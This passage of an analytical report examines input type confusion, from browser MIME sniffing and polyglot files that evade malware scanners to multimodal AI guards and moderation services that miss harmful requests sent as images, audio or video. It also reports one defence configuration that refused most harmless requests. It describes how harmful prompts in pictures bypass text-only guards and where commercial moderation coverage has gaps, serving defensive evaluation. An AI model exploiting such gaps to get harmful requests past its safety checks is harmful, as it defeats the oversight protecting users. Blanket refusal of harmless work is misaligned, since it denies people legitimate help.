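The algorithm was also public, so a site's developers could write a filter that matched it. Barth and Hickson advise browsers to avoid guessing whenever possible and to use the published algorithm if they do guess, because the danger comes from guesses the server did not expect. Programs other than browsers often have no agreed method. *Tug-of-War* (2017) describes how ordinary programs inspect files themselves, ignore the type that the operating system supplies, and do not report their own conclusion back. One PDF reader might flag a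 file as malicious while another on the same computer opens it normally.

The browser makers' solution probably depended most on a clear order of privilege among file types. Web pages can do more harm than photographs, so when a file's type is unclear, a browser can treat it as the less powerful type. Text and images have no such order for a multimodal model, because either can carry a harmful request. An AI filter that finds a mismatch would have to refuse the input or check it as both text and an image. The browser solution therefore does not transfer directly, although a published description of how a model may interpret an input would help the people who write its filters.

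The repair coordinated browsers with sites, but other filters can sit between them. In Mozilla's record of its work on the standard, a developer objected to one proposed form of guessing because Firefox might then display content that a filtering proxy, such as an employer's, would have blocked if it had identified the type correctly.

### What it left to site owners

Site owners still have to label files correctly, which is hardest for unusual types. *Don't Sniff the MIME*, a set of slides, describes sites that accept file types for which the web server has no label, such as a little-used video format that the publishing software WordPress accepted. If the site also omits nosniff, some browsers may guess that the file is HTML, and the old attack works again. *Content Sniffing with Comma Chameleon* (2016) also describes attacks that extract data when a browser reads user content as a type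 other than HTML.

A site can also limit the damage from a wrong guess. *Mime sniffing* recommends either serving uploads from a different origin, in effect a separate web address that holds none of the site's login data, or sending a header that makes the browser download the file instead of displaying it. A script may still run at the separate address, but it has no login to misuse. This leaves the third of the five premises true and makes the fifth false.

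Use of the nosniff header has grown slowly, even though it takes only one line of configuration. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, found it on 311,659 of the million most popular sites, up from 44,315 in August 2015. Some of the remaining sites may not accept uploads and so have little need for it, but those that do rely on correct labels and on the browser's own limits on sniffing.

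## Files valid in several formats, and the scanners that misread them

Browser makers could agree on how to guess a file's type because only a few companies wrote the programs that opened the files. A malware scanner on a mail server has a harder task, because it examines an attachment before delivery, with no information about which program the recipient will use to open it. Some attachments are also valid files of two types at once, which makes them harder to classify than a mislabelled picture.

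### Why one file can satisfy two formats

A polyglot file is valid in two or more formats. Such files can exist because a format's specification requires certain content but seldom forbids everything else. Many formats leave room for comments, descriptive data or padding, which programs skip when they read the file. If the requirements of two formats do not conflict, one file can meet both.

Programs are often less strict than file format specifications because developers want them to open imperfect files. In the conference talk *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*, Lagadec (2025) gives the example of PDF viewers, almost all of which accept some extra content that the specification does not provide for. Lagadec traces this tolerance to the 1990s, when browsers could not open PDFs and publishers could include a short web page telling readers how to get a viewer.

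Some overlaps between formats are intentional. A JAR file, which packages a Java program, extends the ZIP archive format, so software that reads ZIP files can open it. *Toward the Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2022) describes DICOM, a format for medical scans, as flexible by design. DICOM's designers expected people to make files that would also open as ordinary TIFF pictures. A filter that blocked every file with two valid readings would block some legitimate software and hospital images.

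The program that opens a polyglot determines what the user sees. Lagadec demonstrated a small file that opened in a text editor, a web browser or a PDF viewer, depending only on its extension. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes a more worrying example that Dan-Sabin Popescu published in 2012. A customer digitally signs a PDF that authorises a bank transfer, but the file is also a valid TIFF image of the document with a much larger amount. If the bank's computer opens the file as an image, it displays the larger amount, and the signature is still valid because the bytes have not changed.

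### A router in front of the virus scanners

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gmail checks attachments. A fast first stage looks for obvious signs of known malware. If it finds none, a second stage works out the file's type and sends the file to one or more specialised scanners, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. Only these scanners look for subtler malware, each in its own file type.

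A moderation router makes the same decision, also largely to save computing costs, and Google uses Magika for both jobs. In either case, a misidentified file goes to a checker built for something else. If a malicious PDF reaches the scanner for Windows programs, that scanner may work as designed and still find nothing.

Antivirus products make a similar choice internally when they select virus signatures by file type. According to Koch and colleagues, some ignore a file entirely if its type isn't known to be capable of harm.

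### Chameleons and werewolves

In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov tested how easily a sender could exploit these choices. They took five simple test viruses that scanners normally recognise and changed only the file around the malicious code. They checked that a real program, such as Microsoft Office or a Linux archive tool, still handled the altered file, then submitted it to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus products at once. They counted an attack as successful if a scanner recognised the virus in the original file but missed it in the altered one.

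"Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit" reports 45 successful attacks, and all 36 scanners tested were vulnerable. Twenty-one of the attacks were chameleon attacks, a form of input type confusion in which the scanner mistakes the file's type. The other 24 were werewolf attacks, most of which work because the scanner parses the file differently from the program that opens it.

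No attack got past all 36 scanners. One chameleon attack, which involved RAR archives, got past nearly all of them, and the others each got past between 1 and 16. The most successful werewolf attack got past 35. A sender who did not know which scanner the recipient used would often have needed several attempts. Even so, three of the attacks got past Gmail's scanner, which Jana and Shmatikov tested without knowing what it was. The products date from around 2011, so the counts are weak evidence of how those companies' scanners perform now.

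The simplest chameleon attack puts the virus in an archive format that the scanner does not support. Jana and Shmatikov tried 11 formats. The best-equipped scanner did not support 5 of them, and one scanner supported none. A scanner that does not support the format searches the archive without unpacking it, which is closer to a coverage gap than to a wrong guess about the file's type.

Polyglots do not fit neatly into either group, although Jana and Shmatikov class them as werewolves. 20 of the 36 scanners missed a virus in a file that was valid as both a TAR and a ZIP archive. A scanner that identifies this file as TAR and a program that opens it as ZIP are both correct. If the scanner checks the file only as TAR, then F(x) = {TAR} and C(x) = {TAR, ZIP}, which meets the definition of input type confusion even though neither program has misidentified the file.

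### Why a better parser does not settle the matter

Jana and Shmatikov argue that it is close to impossible for a scanner that protects many computers to read each file exactly as the recipient's program will, though that would be the obvious remedy.

Following the format's specification is not enough, because real files often depart from it. They cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows program files in circulation have structural anomalies, so a scanner that rejected malformed files would block a great deal of legitimate software. Each application also has its own way of handling a malformed file. Suppose that n applications might open a file x, and let Sᵢ(x) be what application i extracts from it. A scanner that does not know which application the recipient will use has to examine

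S₁(x) ∪ S₂(x) ∪ … ∪ Sₙ(x)

which means reproducing the behaviour of all n applications, including their bugs.

Reproducing even one program's file parsing is hard. OpenOffice's developers spent years trying to match Microsoft Office, and file processing still accounted for 238 of 743 known compatibility bugs between the two. Jana and Shmatikov also opened one malformed archive with three Linux programs. GNU tar extracted the contents with a warning, and 7-Zip could not extract them. File Roller, a graphical front end for GNU tar, failed too, because it treated the warning as an error.

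A more lenient parser is not necessarily safer. Many scanners ignore checksums, the values that reveal whether data is damaged, so that they can also look for viruses in damaged archives. In the attack that got past 35 scanners, however, the archive program detected a bad checksum, recovered, and extracted an infected file that the scanners had missed.

The scanner's makers would also need to know which versions of which programs are installed on every protected computer. When a program changed how it parses files, they would have to rewrite code, which is much more work than adding a virus signature to a list.

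Much of this argument depends on the scanner's operator not knowing which program will open the file. A company that runs both a safety filter and the model behind it knows which decoder the model uses and can give the filter the same one. Jana and Shmatikov report that two of their attacks on compressed files failed against the open-source scanner ClamAV because it used essentially the same decompression code as the program that opened the files. An AI agent that can open files with many tools is closer to the mail server's situation.

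The browsers' rule about signatures does not help malware scanners much either. It works for browsers because they only need to distinguish a few scriptable types from a short list of others. Scanners handle many more formats, including some that a file's opening bytes do not identify. Koch and colleagues consider a stricter rule requiring every format to put its signature in the same fixed place, so that no file could carry two. They regard this as impractical because it would make an enormous number of existing files invalid, including ZIP and DICOM files.

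### Four products and 199 missed files

Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested four commercial malware detectors to help an organisation decide what to buy. The team, led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, sent 2,554 malicious and 982 harmless files across a test network. The malicious files included 199 polyglots, each combining a malicious JAR file with a GIF or JPEG picture, and none of the four products detected any of these.

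The products also did badly on ordinary malicious JAR files, which makes the result harder to interpret.

| Product | Ordinary malicious JARs detected (of 325) | Malicious polyglots detected (of 199) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-based, on each computer | 8.9% | 0 |
| Machine learning, on each computer | 0% | 0 |
| Machine learning, on the network, without running the file | 24.9% | 0 |
| Machine learning, on the network, running the file | 20.9% | 0 |

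The second product detected only Windows programs, so its result of zero is not evidence about polyglots. Together, the four caught 30% of the ordinary JARs. At that rate they would have caught about 60 of the 199 polyglots, so bad luck does not explain why they caught none.

Bridges and colleagues conclude only that the result "suggests" that detection depends on first determining the file's type. Koch and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, also say they cannot prove the cause, but they think the products probably identified the files as pictures and never analysed the Java code.

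Novelty is another possible cause. The polyglots were meant to be files that no vendor had seen, whereas most of the other malware came from a public collection. The signature-based product caught 51% of the public 32-bit Windows malware but only 3% of the new malware of that type, so novelty alone could account for its failure to detect any of the polyglots. Novelty is a weaker explanation for the two network products, which caught 40% and 55% of the new Windows malware, though they may handle Windows programs better than Java. The published results do not include scans of the same JAR files without the pictures, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

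### Polyglots in real attacks

Between November 2022 and January 2023, Koch and colleagues searched public threat reports for evidence that criminals use polyglots. They found 15 attack chains (sequences of steps in an intrusion) that included one. They also obtained 30 distinct samples, and in 16 of them the visible half of the file was an image.

One of the attacks delivered IcedID, a banking trojan that the security company Check Point ranked as the fourth most widespread malware of 2022. The victim opened what looked like a help file and saw a harmless window, while a second reading of the same file started the malware. In another attack, the North Korean group Lazarus used a bitmap image that Windows could also run as an application.

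The true number of such attacks is probably higher than 15. Koch and colleagues note that reports do not always use the word "polyglot", and their search would have missed unreported attacks. But not all 15 involved a scanner choosing the wrong tests. In some, the attackers added a script to a Windows program while Microsoft's digital signature remained valid, so they benefited from the trust that users and security software place in signed files. The survey shows that attackers find polyglots useful, mainly for avoiding detection, but does not measure how often polyglots got through because of a scanner's decision about file type.

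### Detectors and what their scores mean

By default, the standard Unix utility "file" stops at the first type it matches. In their 2022 study, Koch and colleagues found that it did not detect polyglots even when set to keep looking.

For the later study, the team wrote a program that generates polyglots resembling those in the threat reports. The training set contained more than 1.1 million of these polyglots and 25,192 ordinary files, and the test set contained 213,109 polyglots and 9,975 ordinary files. They trained a neural network, PolyConv, that examines a file's raw bytes without first assuming a type. One version detects whether the file is a polyglot, and the other lists every format it finds so that a router could send the file to several scanners.

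They compared PolyConv with five existing tools by F1 score, the measure used for Magika. Here precision is the share of flagged files that really are polyglots, and recall is the share of polyglots that the tool flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A tool needs both to score well. At 100% precision and 50% recall, for instance, the score is only 67%.

| Task | Best existing tool | PolyConv |
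|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a file is a polyglot | 93.32% | 99.20% |
| Naming every format in the file | 83.74% | 99.47% |

On the first task, the existing tools' errors were mostly missed polyglots. On the second, some also labelled JavaScript and PowerShell scripts as plain text, which counted as an error. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring may seem unfair, but argue that an analyst needs to know whether a file is a harmless log or a working script.

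The result in the first row is less impressive because about 96% of the test files were polyglots. A program that called every file a polyglot would have an F1 score of 97.7%, higher than any of the existing tools. With so few ordinary files in the set, PolyConv could have scored 99.20% whether it wrongly flagged none of them or about a third. Its area under the precision-recall curve was above 0.999, which suggests that the real figure is much nearer to none.

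False alarms matter more in real traffic, where polyglots are presumably rare. Suppose 100 of every million uploads are polyglots, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary files. Per million uploads, it would catch 99 polyglots and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

The results may also not carry over to polyglots that the team did not generate. Koch and colleagues sensibly copied the format pairs and methods that real attackers had used. They also kept the files used to build the polyglots out of the set of ordinary files, so that PolyConv could not succeed by recognising a familiar file with something added. But the same program produced the polyglots for both training and testing, so the test measures performance on files made in familiar ways. The team warns that PolyConv may do worse on formats missing from its training data, such as Microsoft Office documents,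 and on files too large for it to read in full. All the published scores come from generated files, though the 30 real samples would have made a small but valuable second test.

For images, Koch and colleagues also tried removing the second format instead of detecting it. Hand-written rules for spotting extra content in images had found only 82% of the polyglots. Their tool ImSan re-encodes the picture without its metadata. It cleaned all 392 image polyglots in a random sample, which the team kept small so they could check every result by eye. This suggests that the failure rate on similar files is probably below 1%, but the team did not test files designed to survive cleaning. ImSan also preserves the visible picture, so a moderation filter would still have to check it.

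### One label per file

Learned file-type classifiers have improved quickly on ordinary files. Google's Magika reached its first stable version in November 2025, and *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month. According to Google figures that Nasr and colleagues quote, using Magika to route files within the company let specialised scanners examine 11% more files and cut the share of unidentified files to 3%.

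Magika was not designed to handle polyglots. Fratantonio and colleagues say in the notes published with the 2024 model that it gives a single content type, so it will not assign a polyglot to two categories. The examples in the current documentation still show one label per file. The limit arises because the network gives every type a probability and the probabilities must add up to 1, so evidence for a second format lowers the score of the first.

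Lagadec's talk includes a file from a 2020 attack that is both a Windows installer and a JAR. Magika sometimes labels it an installer and sometimes a JAR. Either label is correct, but a router that acts on a single label runs the tests for only one format, so F(x) has one member. If the consumer may read the file in two ways, C(x) has two members, and one reading goes unchecked however accurate the classifier is. To avoid this, the router needs a classifier that can return several labels, as PolyConv does, or a rule that limits how the consumer may read the file.

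A single-label classifier can also misidentify a file with only one format. Nasr and colleagues changed a few bytes in files of seven common formats while keeping the files usable. Changing 13 bytes caused Magika to misidentify the files in 90% of cases. With Google's permission, the team then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. The demonstration worked only under certain conditions, partly because Gmail also appears to route files by extension.

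Magika's developers had never presented it as resistant to deliberate attack, but at the time Gmail used the same model that Google had published, so anyone could study it. Retraining the model and keeping the new version private reduced the attack's success rate with 10 changed bytes to 35%, but attackers with more computing power could recover most of the lost success rate. Nasr and colleagues developed a stronger defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail. Against this defence, a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

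Lagadec believes the underlying mistake is to guess a file's type from its contents alone. Operating systems usually choose a program by the file's extension, so the extension is good evidence of how the recipient will read the file. In a case Japan's computer emergency team reported in 2023, the "file" command identified a document as a PDF, but its extension was .doc, so Word opened it and ran a malicious macro. Lagadec is testing a method that starts from the formats an extension allows and checks whether the contents match one of them.

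Jana and Shmatikov found that every scanner they tested ignored the file extension, because a user can open a file with any program. For the same reason, they doubted that rewriting the extension to match the type the scanner inferred would be enough. The extension may be better treated as evidence of which program will open the file than of what the file contains. It is useful to a filter when the program that receives the file obeys the extension, and much less useful when a person or an agent can choose another program.

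Lagadec says that misidentified scripts are a much more common problem than polyglots in his work on malware detection. He describes a harmless message in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that Magika labelled as a PowerShell script and the PowerShell scanner then blocked. The routing error caused a false alarm instead of a missed threat because the wrong scanner was stricter than the right one.

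### Are AI services exposed?

*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch et al., 2025), the conference version of the 2024 study, lists "generative AI web interfaces" among the systems for which polyglots are a problem. The 2024 study included no tests of such interfaces, and the 2025 abstract reports no results for them. The claim is an inference from the fact that these services, like malware scanners, identify a file's format before deciding how to handle it.

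The inference is reasonable, but the most dangerous format pairs for a chat model are probably different from those used in real attacks. In all 30 samples from real attacks, the hidden half was a script, a program or an archive. A chat model that receives only an image's pixels cannot run a Java program stored in the same file. For that model C(x) = {image}, so the polyglots that all four commercial products missed would leave nothing the model reads unchecked.

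Popescu's bank transfer example applies more directly to a multimodal model, which could read the file as either a PDF or a picture. A filter might check the document with the small amount while the model reads the one with the large amount. Pairs that hide an archive or a script matter more for an agent that can unpack files and run code, since its C(x) includes those readings.

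## What has been measured on multimodal moderation

A harmful request can get past a text-only guard without a polyglot file or a false label. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a coverage gap that involved only ordinary image files.

### The same requests, typed and pictured

The team took its 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing AI models. The words were undisguised in both the typed and image versions, so clever wording could not explain a missed request.

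Two of the guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, read only text. The third, GuardReasoner-VL, also reads images. Each guard either returned a fixed refusal or passed the original message unchanged to Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Guard | Typed requests blocked | Pictured requests blocked | Harmful answers to pictured requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6% |
| WildGuard | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 4% |
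| Llama Guard 3 | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 4% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues also sent harmless requests in both forms and calculated how well each guard separated them from the harmful ones:

D = H − B

H is the percentage of harmful requests that the guard blocked, and B is the percentage of harmless requests that it blocked. D is zero both for a guard that blocks everything and for one that blocks nothing.

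On typed requests, WildGuard's D was 87 points against ordinary harmless requests and 22 points against harmless requests that sound harmful. Llama Guard 3's D was 80 and 71 points, respectively. When the requests were given as pictures, both guards had a D of exactly zero against either set. GuardReasoner-VL separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well whether they were typed or given as pictures.

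The typed results also make WildGuard's perfect score less impressive. A D of 22 means it blocked about 78% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with about 10% for Llama Guard 3. Zhang and colleagues do not vouch for the exact rates on harmless requests, which come from a single target model.

The two text-only guards scored zero on pictures because they never received any, so a larger sample would not change those results. A guard that reads images closed this coverage gap.

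### Two models behind the same guards

Qwen3-VL refused most of the requests without a guard. It gave harmful answers to 3% of the typed requests and 6% of the requests given as images, so a guard had little to prevent. The drop from 6% to 4% with the text-only guards is probably chance, since neither guard blocked any of the images.

The team repeated the pictured requests with Pixtral, a 12-billion-parameter model. The model gave harmful answers 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

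The fifth premise, that nothing later stops the harm, was therefore mostly false for Qwen3-VL and true for Pixtral in more than half of the cases. The fourth premise, that the skipped checker would have caught what the others missed, was true for almost every request. To learn how much the model behind a guard would refuse, an operator needs to test that model without the guard, separately for each modality, because the guard's documentation can't provide this information.

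### Counting the guard's refusals separately

Published evaluations usually report how often a guarded system refuses or how often an attack succeeds. Both figures combine the effects of the guard and the model. In the earlier example with a text-only guard, all 91 refusals came from the model, InternVL3. With a multimodal guard in front of the same model, the system refused all 100 pictured requests, and the guard made 99 of those refusals.

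Zhang and colleagues could separate the two because a blocked message never reaches the model. A refusal therefore comes either from the guard or from the model, and the guard's refusals all have the same fixed wording. The team counted exact matches to that wording as blocks and used a judge model to count the remaining refusals. If G is the number of blocks and M the number of refusals by the model, then

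guard's share = G / (G + M)

They calculated this share for WildGuard placed in front of InternVL3 and Pixtral. In two of the three settings, they disguised the requests as another kind of text.

| What WildGuard read | Blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless sentence, with the request in a picture | 0 | All of the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41–45% |
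| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row cannot occur in a running service, because only the attacker and the evaluator have the original request. It can occur in an evaluation if the test software gives the guard the benchmark's original wording and the model the disguised version. Readers would then credit WildGuard with stopping an attack it never received.

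The team devised this analysis after collecting the first data, which would normally weaken it, but the predictions they then registered held when tested on 20 new combinations of settings.

The number of requests a guard blocks can overstate how much harm it prevents. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 disguised requests, but harmful answers fell by only 9 to 20 per 100 compared with no guard. The model would presumably have refused many of the other blocked requests anyway, or given useless answers.

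### A defence that depends on whether a picture is attached

ECSO, a defence published in 2024, comes closer to deciding by input type. The model first answers as usual, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model describes the attached picture in text and writes a new answer using the description instead of the picture. When no picture is attached, the software returns the first answer unchanged.

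On one of Google's Gemini models, disguised text requests produced harmful answers 69% of the time without a defence and 68% with the ECSO defence. When the evaluators attached an unrelated picture to the same requests, the rate with ECSO fell to 5%. Without a defence, adding the picture changed the rate little. In a comparison of pictures, a blank white image worked about as well as one with a caption on it. The image helped because it met the condition for running the rest of ECSO, not because ECSO detected anything harmful in it.

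Most of that drop came from how the test software filled in ECSO's later steps. Each of those steps includes a copy of the user's request, and the software had used the original wording instead of the disguised version. When the steps used the disguised version, the benefit fell from 63 points to 3, which was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the original wording helped ECSO to recognise harmful answers, but supplying it only to the judging step made no significant difference. In the two cases where the original wording had a large effect, most of that effect came from supplying it to the step that writes the new answer. At that step, the model was answering a plainly worded harmful request, which it was much more likely to refuse than the disguised one.

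The same choice affected other defences to different degrees. The next table gives the fall in harmful answers, in percentage points, across two models and two disguises. SemanticSmooth, the third defence, rewrites the input several ways and chooses among the resulting answers.

| Defence | Fall when it reads the original request | Fall when it reads the request as sent |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 38 to 59 | 9 to 20 |
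| ECSO | 8 to 38 | −4 to 7 |
| SemanticSmooth | 2 to 57 | 4 to 58 |

SemanticSmooth works well against one disguise and poorly against the other. Its results hardly depend on what the evaluator lets it read, because its protection comes from rewriting the message, and it rewrites the disguised version in either case. ECSO's benefit disappears in a realistic comparison.

ECSO's reference software has only one field for the request, so it can't distinguish the original wording from the disguised wording. Zhang and colleagues found related hazards in other released code, but they found no other published result that the problem had inflated. They also found that the configuration with the best safety score on the Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests, which means that much of its apparent safety came from refusing most requests, harmful or not.

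### Whether one guard for every modality is enough

GuardReasoner-VL closed the gap between text and pictures. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published results on how far the same approach extends to audio and video. Their benchmark, Omni-UBench, has 183,977 samples from 37 sources. They tested seven general models and eight guards on it, three of which they had trained themselves on a separate part of the data.

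The table shows recall, the share of harmful inputs that a model flags, for the larger versions of two unified guards and the lighter MultiGuard, along with the average.

| Input | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni | MultiGuard | Average of tested models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86% | 87% | 96% | 86% |
| Image | 93% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| Audio | 95% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| Video | 26% | 8% | 98% | 42% |
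| Text and image | 44% | 98% | 98% | 83% |
| Text and audio | 86% | 95% | 97% | 87% |
| Text and video | 53% | 73% | 99% | 76% |
| Text, image and audio | 90% | 99% | 99% | 89% |
| Text, video and audio | 87% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

MultiGuard's high recall is weak evidence that it recognises harm, because it also flags many inputs that contain nothing harmful. Wang and colleagues replaced harmful content with filler words, blank images, silent recordings and blank videos of matching size or length. MultiGuard, which otherwise looks like the best of the three filters, still flagged 90% of the filler text, 79% of the blank images, 84% of the silent recordings and 55% of the blank videos. The other two, OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, flagged at most 2% of each kind.

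The other model with near-perfect recall on video, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, flagged half of the blank videos. Without these two models, average recall on video alone falls from 42% to 31%. Zhang and colleagues' text-only guards made the opposite error, passing every picture regardless of content. In both studies, the guards' verdicts depended little on the content, which only became clear from tests on inputs without harmful content.

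Video is the clearest weakness. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 8% of harmful videos sent alone but 98% of harmful inputs that combined text, video and audio, possibly because the combined samples also express the harm in words or speech, which the guard handles better. General leniency does not explain its low recall on video, since it also flagged 47% of the harmless questions about videos in another test set. MiMo-V2.5, the general model with the best overall score in the benchmark, caught 65% of the harmful videos.

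Filters also perform unevenly on combinations of text and images. On a test set of cases like the rooftop example from Zhu and colleagues, their OmniGuard caught 8%, GuardReasoner-Omni caught 73%, and the average was 39%.

Wang and colleagues also included a test set close to Zhang and colleagues' design, with harmful words in a picture and a harmless typed instruction. OmniGuard caught 77% of these attacks and GuardReasoner-Omni caught 95%. But when the researchers paired harmless pictures with typed instructions that often accompany attacks, GuardReasoner-Omni wrongly flagged 74% of the pairs and OmniGuard wrongly flagged 3%.

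A unified guard removes the router's choice among checkers, but it may still judge video poorly. By the definition of F(x), "video" counts as checked whenever a guard that can read video receives it, even if that guard misses 92 of every 100 harmful videos. The failure is then a weak checker rather than input type confusion, but the harmful video still reaches the model.

Some of the general models in the benchmark, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, were old by October 2026, and newer ones may do better on video. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni are recent examples of the unified approach, so their results are more direct evidence of whether it works.

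### What commercial services accept

Most developers buy moderation from a cloud provider instead of running a research guard model. OpenAI's *Moderation*, AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* and documentation from Microsoft list the inputs that four of these services accept.

| Service | Inputs it checks | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Text and images | Does not classify audio; gives an image sent alone a score of 0 in seven text-only categories |
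| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Text, and PNG or JPEG images if the developer turns image checks on | Does not support images with embedded video; evaluates only the first 100 words in an image |
| Google Cloud Model Armor, called directly | Text, PDF, CSV and Microsoft Office files, and JPEG, PNG or BMP images | Does not support audio or video; skips images inside documents; reports a failure for images in unsupported regions |
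| Microsoft Content Safety, image-with-text check | An image and accompanying text | Examines only the first frame of an animation; reads at most 1,000 characters from an image |

None of the four lists speech or ordinary video files among the inputs it checks. Microsoft's broader guardrail system covers the models the company sells on its cloud platform, but not the prompts and responses that audio models such as Whisper process.

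OpenAI's moderation system accepts images, but seven of its 13 categories apply only to text, including hate, harassment and advice on committing crimes. A photograph of a page explaining how to shoplift would therefore score 0 for criminal advice, and a developer might mistake that for a clean result. A separate field in the response lists the input types each category's score covers, and an empty list means the score covers neither the text nor the image. An application has to read both the score and this list to distinguish harmless content from unchecked content.

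Google's service signals more clearly when it cannot screen an image in a particular region, by including the word FAILURE in its response. The application still has to decide whether to stop the message. Many developers would want the message to continue during an outage, but this lets unchecked images through.

The text limits can cause a different failure, a parsing disagreement, in which the filter and the model both treat the input as an image but extract different text from it. A photographed contract may contain several hundred words, but AWS's filter evaluates only the first 100, while the model may read the whole page. Microsoft's limit of 1,000 characters has the same effect on long pages, and its service reads words in an image only if the developer turns on text recognition.

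Google's Model Armor screens the text of a PDF but not the pictures in it, so it would not check the photograph of the whiteboard in the earlier sales report example. The service's two main methods also do not screen an image sent in the same request as text, which is how people normally ask a chat assistant about a photograph. A developer could have the question and the photograph checked separately, but neither check would cover the two together.

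Coverage also depends on how an application connects to the service. Google Cloud lists six ways of integrating Model Armor with other products. Five scan only text, and the sixth scans text and documents. An operator might read that Model Armor screens images, turn it on through one of these integrations, and get no image screening. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* date the image feature to June 25, 2026.

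AWS's model interface accepts more types of content than its guardrail can examine. AWS says a message to a model can contain documents, video and audio as well as text and images, but according to its *GuardrailContentBlock*, a block marked for the guardrail can hold only text or an image. The sample code for AWS's image filter leaves images out of the checks for criminal misconduct and prompt attacks, so a developer who copied it unchanged would check images for only four of the six categories.

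Providers also accept different image formats. Alibaba Cloud's *Multimodal Content Moderation Service* accepts HEIC, a format many phones use for photographs, but AWS and Google do not. An application that uses AWS or Google has to convert HEIC photographs, reject them, or pass them on unchecked. Alibaba also accepts SVG files, which contain instructions for drawing a picture. Coverage of these files depends on whether the service renders the picture, reads the instructions, or does both.

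### Programs between the application and the service

Many companies send their AI traffic through a gateway, a program that forwards requests to several providers and can call a moderation service on the way. The gateway then acts as the router, and it can cover less than the moderation service does.

LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, can send attached documents to Google's Model Armor. It chooses how to scan an attachment from the declared MIME type, the declared format or the file extension, all of which the sender can supply. It scans PDF, Office, CSV and plain text files and passes other types, including images, through unscanned. This documented rule meets the first premise, that the filter chooses checks by type, and probably the second, that the sender can influence the choice. A wrong label would matter only if neither Google's service nor the model's own interface rejected the mismatch,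 which can't be determined from the rule alone.

Bifrost, another gateway, can send images to AWS's guardrail but not PDFs or other file attachments. LiteLLM has the opposite gap, so a company that switched from LiteLLM to Bifrost, and changed the moderation service behind it, would go from unchecked images to unchecked documents. This would happen even if both programs identified every file correctly.

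*Azure Content Safety*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for a guardrail library, describes a simple way to infer the input type. The library receives a single string. If the string is the path of an existing file, the library uploads that file for image analysis. Otherwise, it sends the string for text analysis. This rule can lead to the wrong check only when text happens to match a real file path, and such text is unlikely to be harmful in itself.

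A gateway can also discard filter results of a type it doesn't recognise. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* explains that the company's plugin ignored such results from Google's service before version 3.14 and now blocks the request. When the plugin ignored them, a new Google filter could detect a violation and the plugin would not act on it. Blocking is safer, but it can stop harmless requests when Google adds a filter.

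### The record of incidents

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues document a public incident in which a misidentified input type let harmful content through an AI moderation service. Both teams worked with test systems, and their results do not show how often such failures have affected users. The closest documented case is the malicious PDF that Nasr and colleagues got past Gmail's scanner, but that was an authorised test of malware detection.

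Incidents of this kind would be hard to recognise, so a low count of public incidents would be weak evidence that the problem is rare. If a text-only guard passes a message with a harmful picture, its log may show the same verdict as for a harmless message. An investigator would need to know which parts of the message the guard had read, and OpenAI's field for applied input types helps with this. Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* describes a similar field that shows whether text or an image led to a flag, though it would not show whether the service had checked the other part.

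### Where the comparison with file formats breaks down

If a browser treats a file only as an image, the file cannot run a script, whatever words the picture contains, so identifying the format correctly removes most of the danger. This does not protect a multimodal model, because the model can read the words in a picture and act on them. All 100 of Zhang and colleagues' pictured requests were images, so a perfect file type detector would have labelled every one correctly.

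Correctly labeling the files as images would not have identified the right checker either. An image checker that cannot read text might have passed all 100 pictures, and a router that used only the file format would have recorded them as checked.

OpenAI's categories suggest a more exact way to record coverage. Instead of listing only the types that a filter checked, an operator could list pairs of a type and a kind of harm. Let H be the set of harms that the policy covers and K(x) the set of pairs for which a checker examined input x. The unchecked pairs are then

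(C(x) × H) \ K(x)

where C(x) × H pairs every type that the consumer may read with every harm in the policy. For an image sent alone to OpenAI's service, C(x) has one member and H has 13, which makes 13 pairs. The service checks six of them and leaves seven, even though a simple list of types would show no gap.

Even this record depends on knowing what the model can read. A file format usually has a written specification that shows developers which readings of a file are valid. No specification lists the words a particular model will recognise in a blurred photograph or the speech it will understand in a noisy recording. An operator has to find out by testing, and the answer can change with the model. A replacement that reads smaller print would add words to C(x) that the old model had missed, even if the service still accepted the same files.

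## Type labels on the inputs that agents receive from tools

When an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by calling tools, takes in material from a tool, the type label comes from the tool instead of the user's software. People who upload a photograph to a chat assistant usually know what is in it, but a tool may return a web page, a database record or a scanned receipt that nobody in the conversation has looked at. If a filter gets the type of that material wrong, the agent may act on unchecked content, within the permissions its operator has set.

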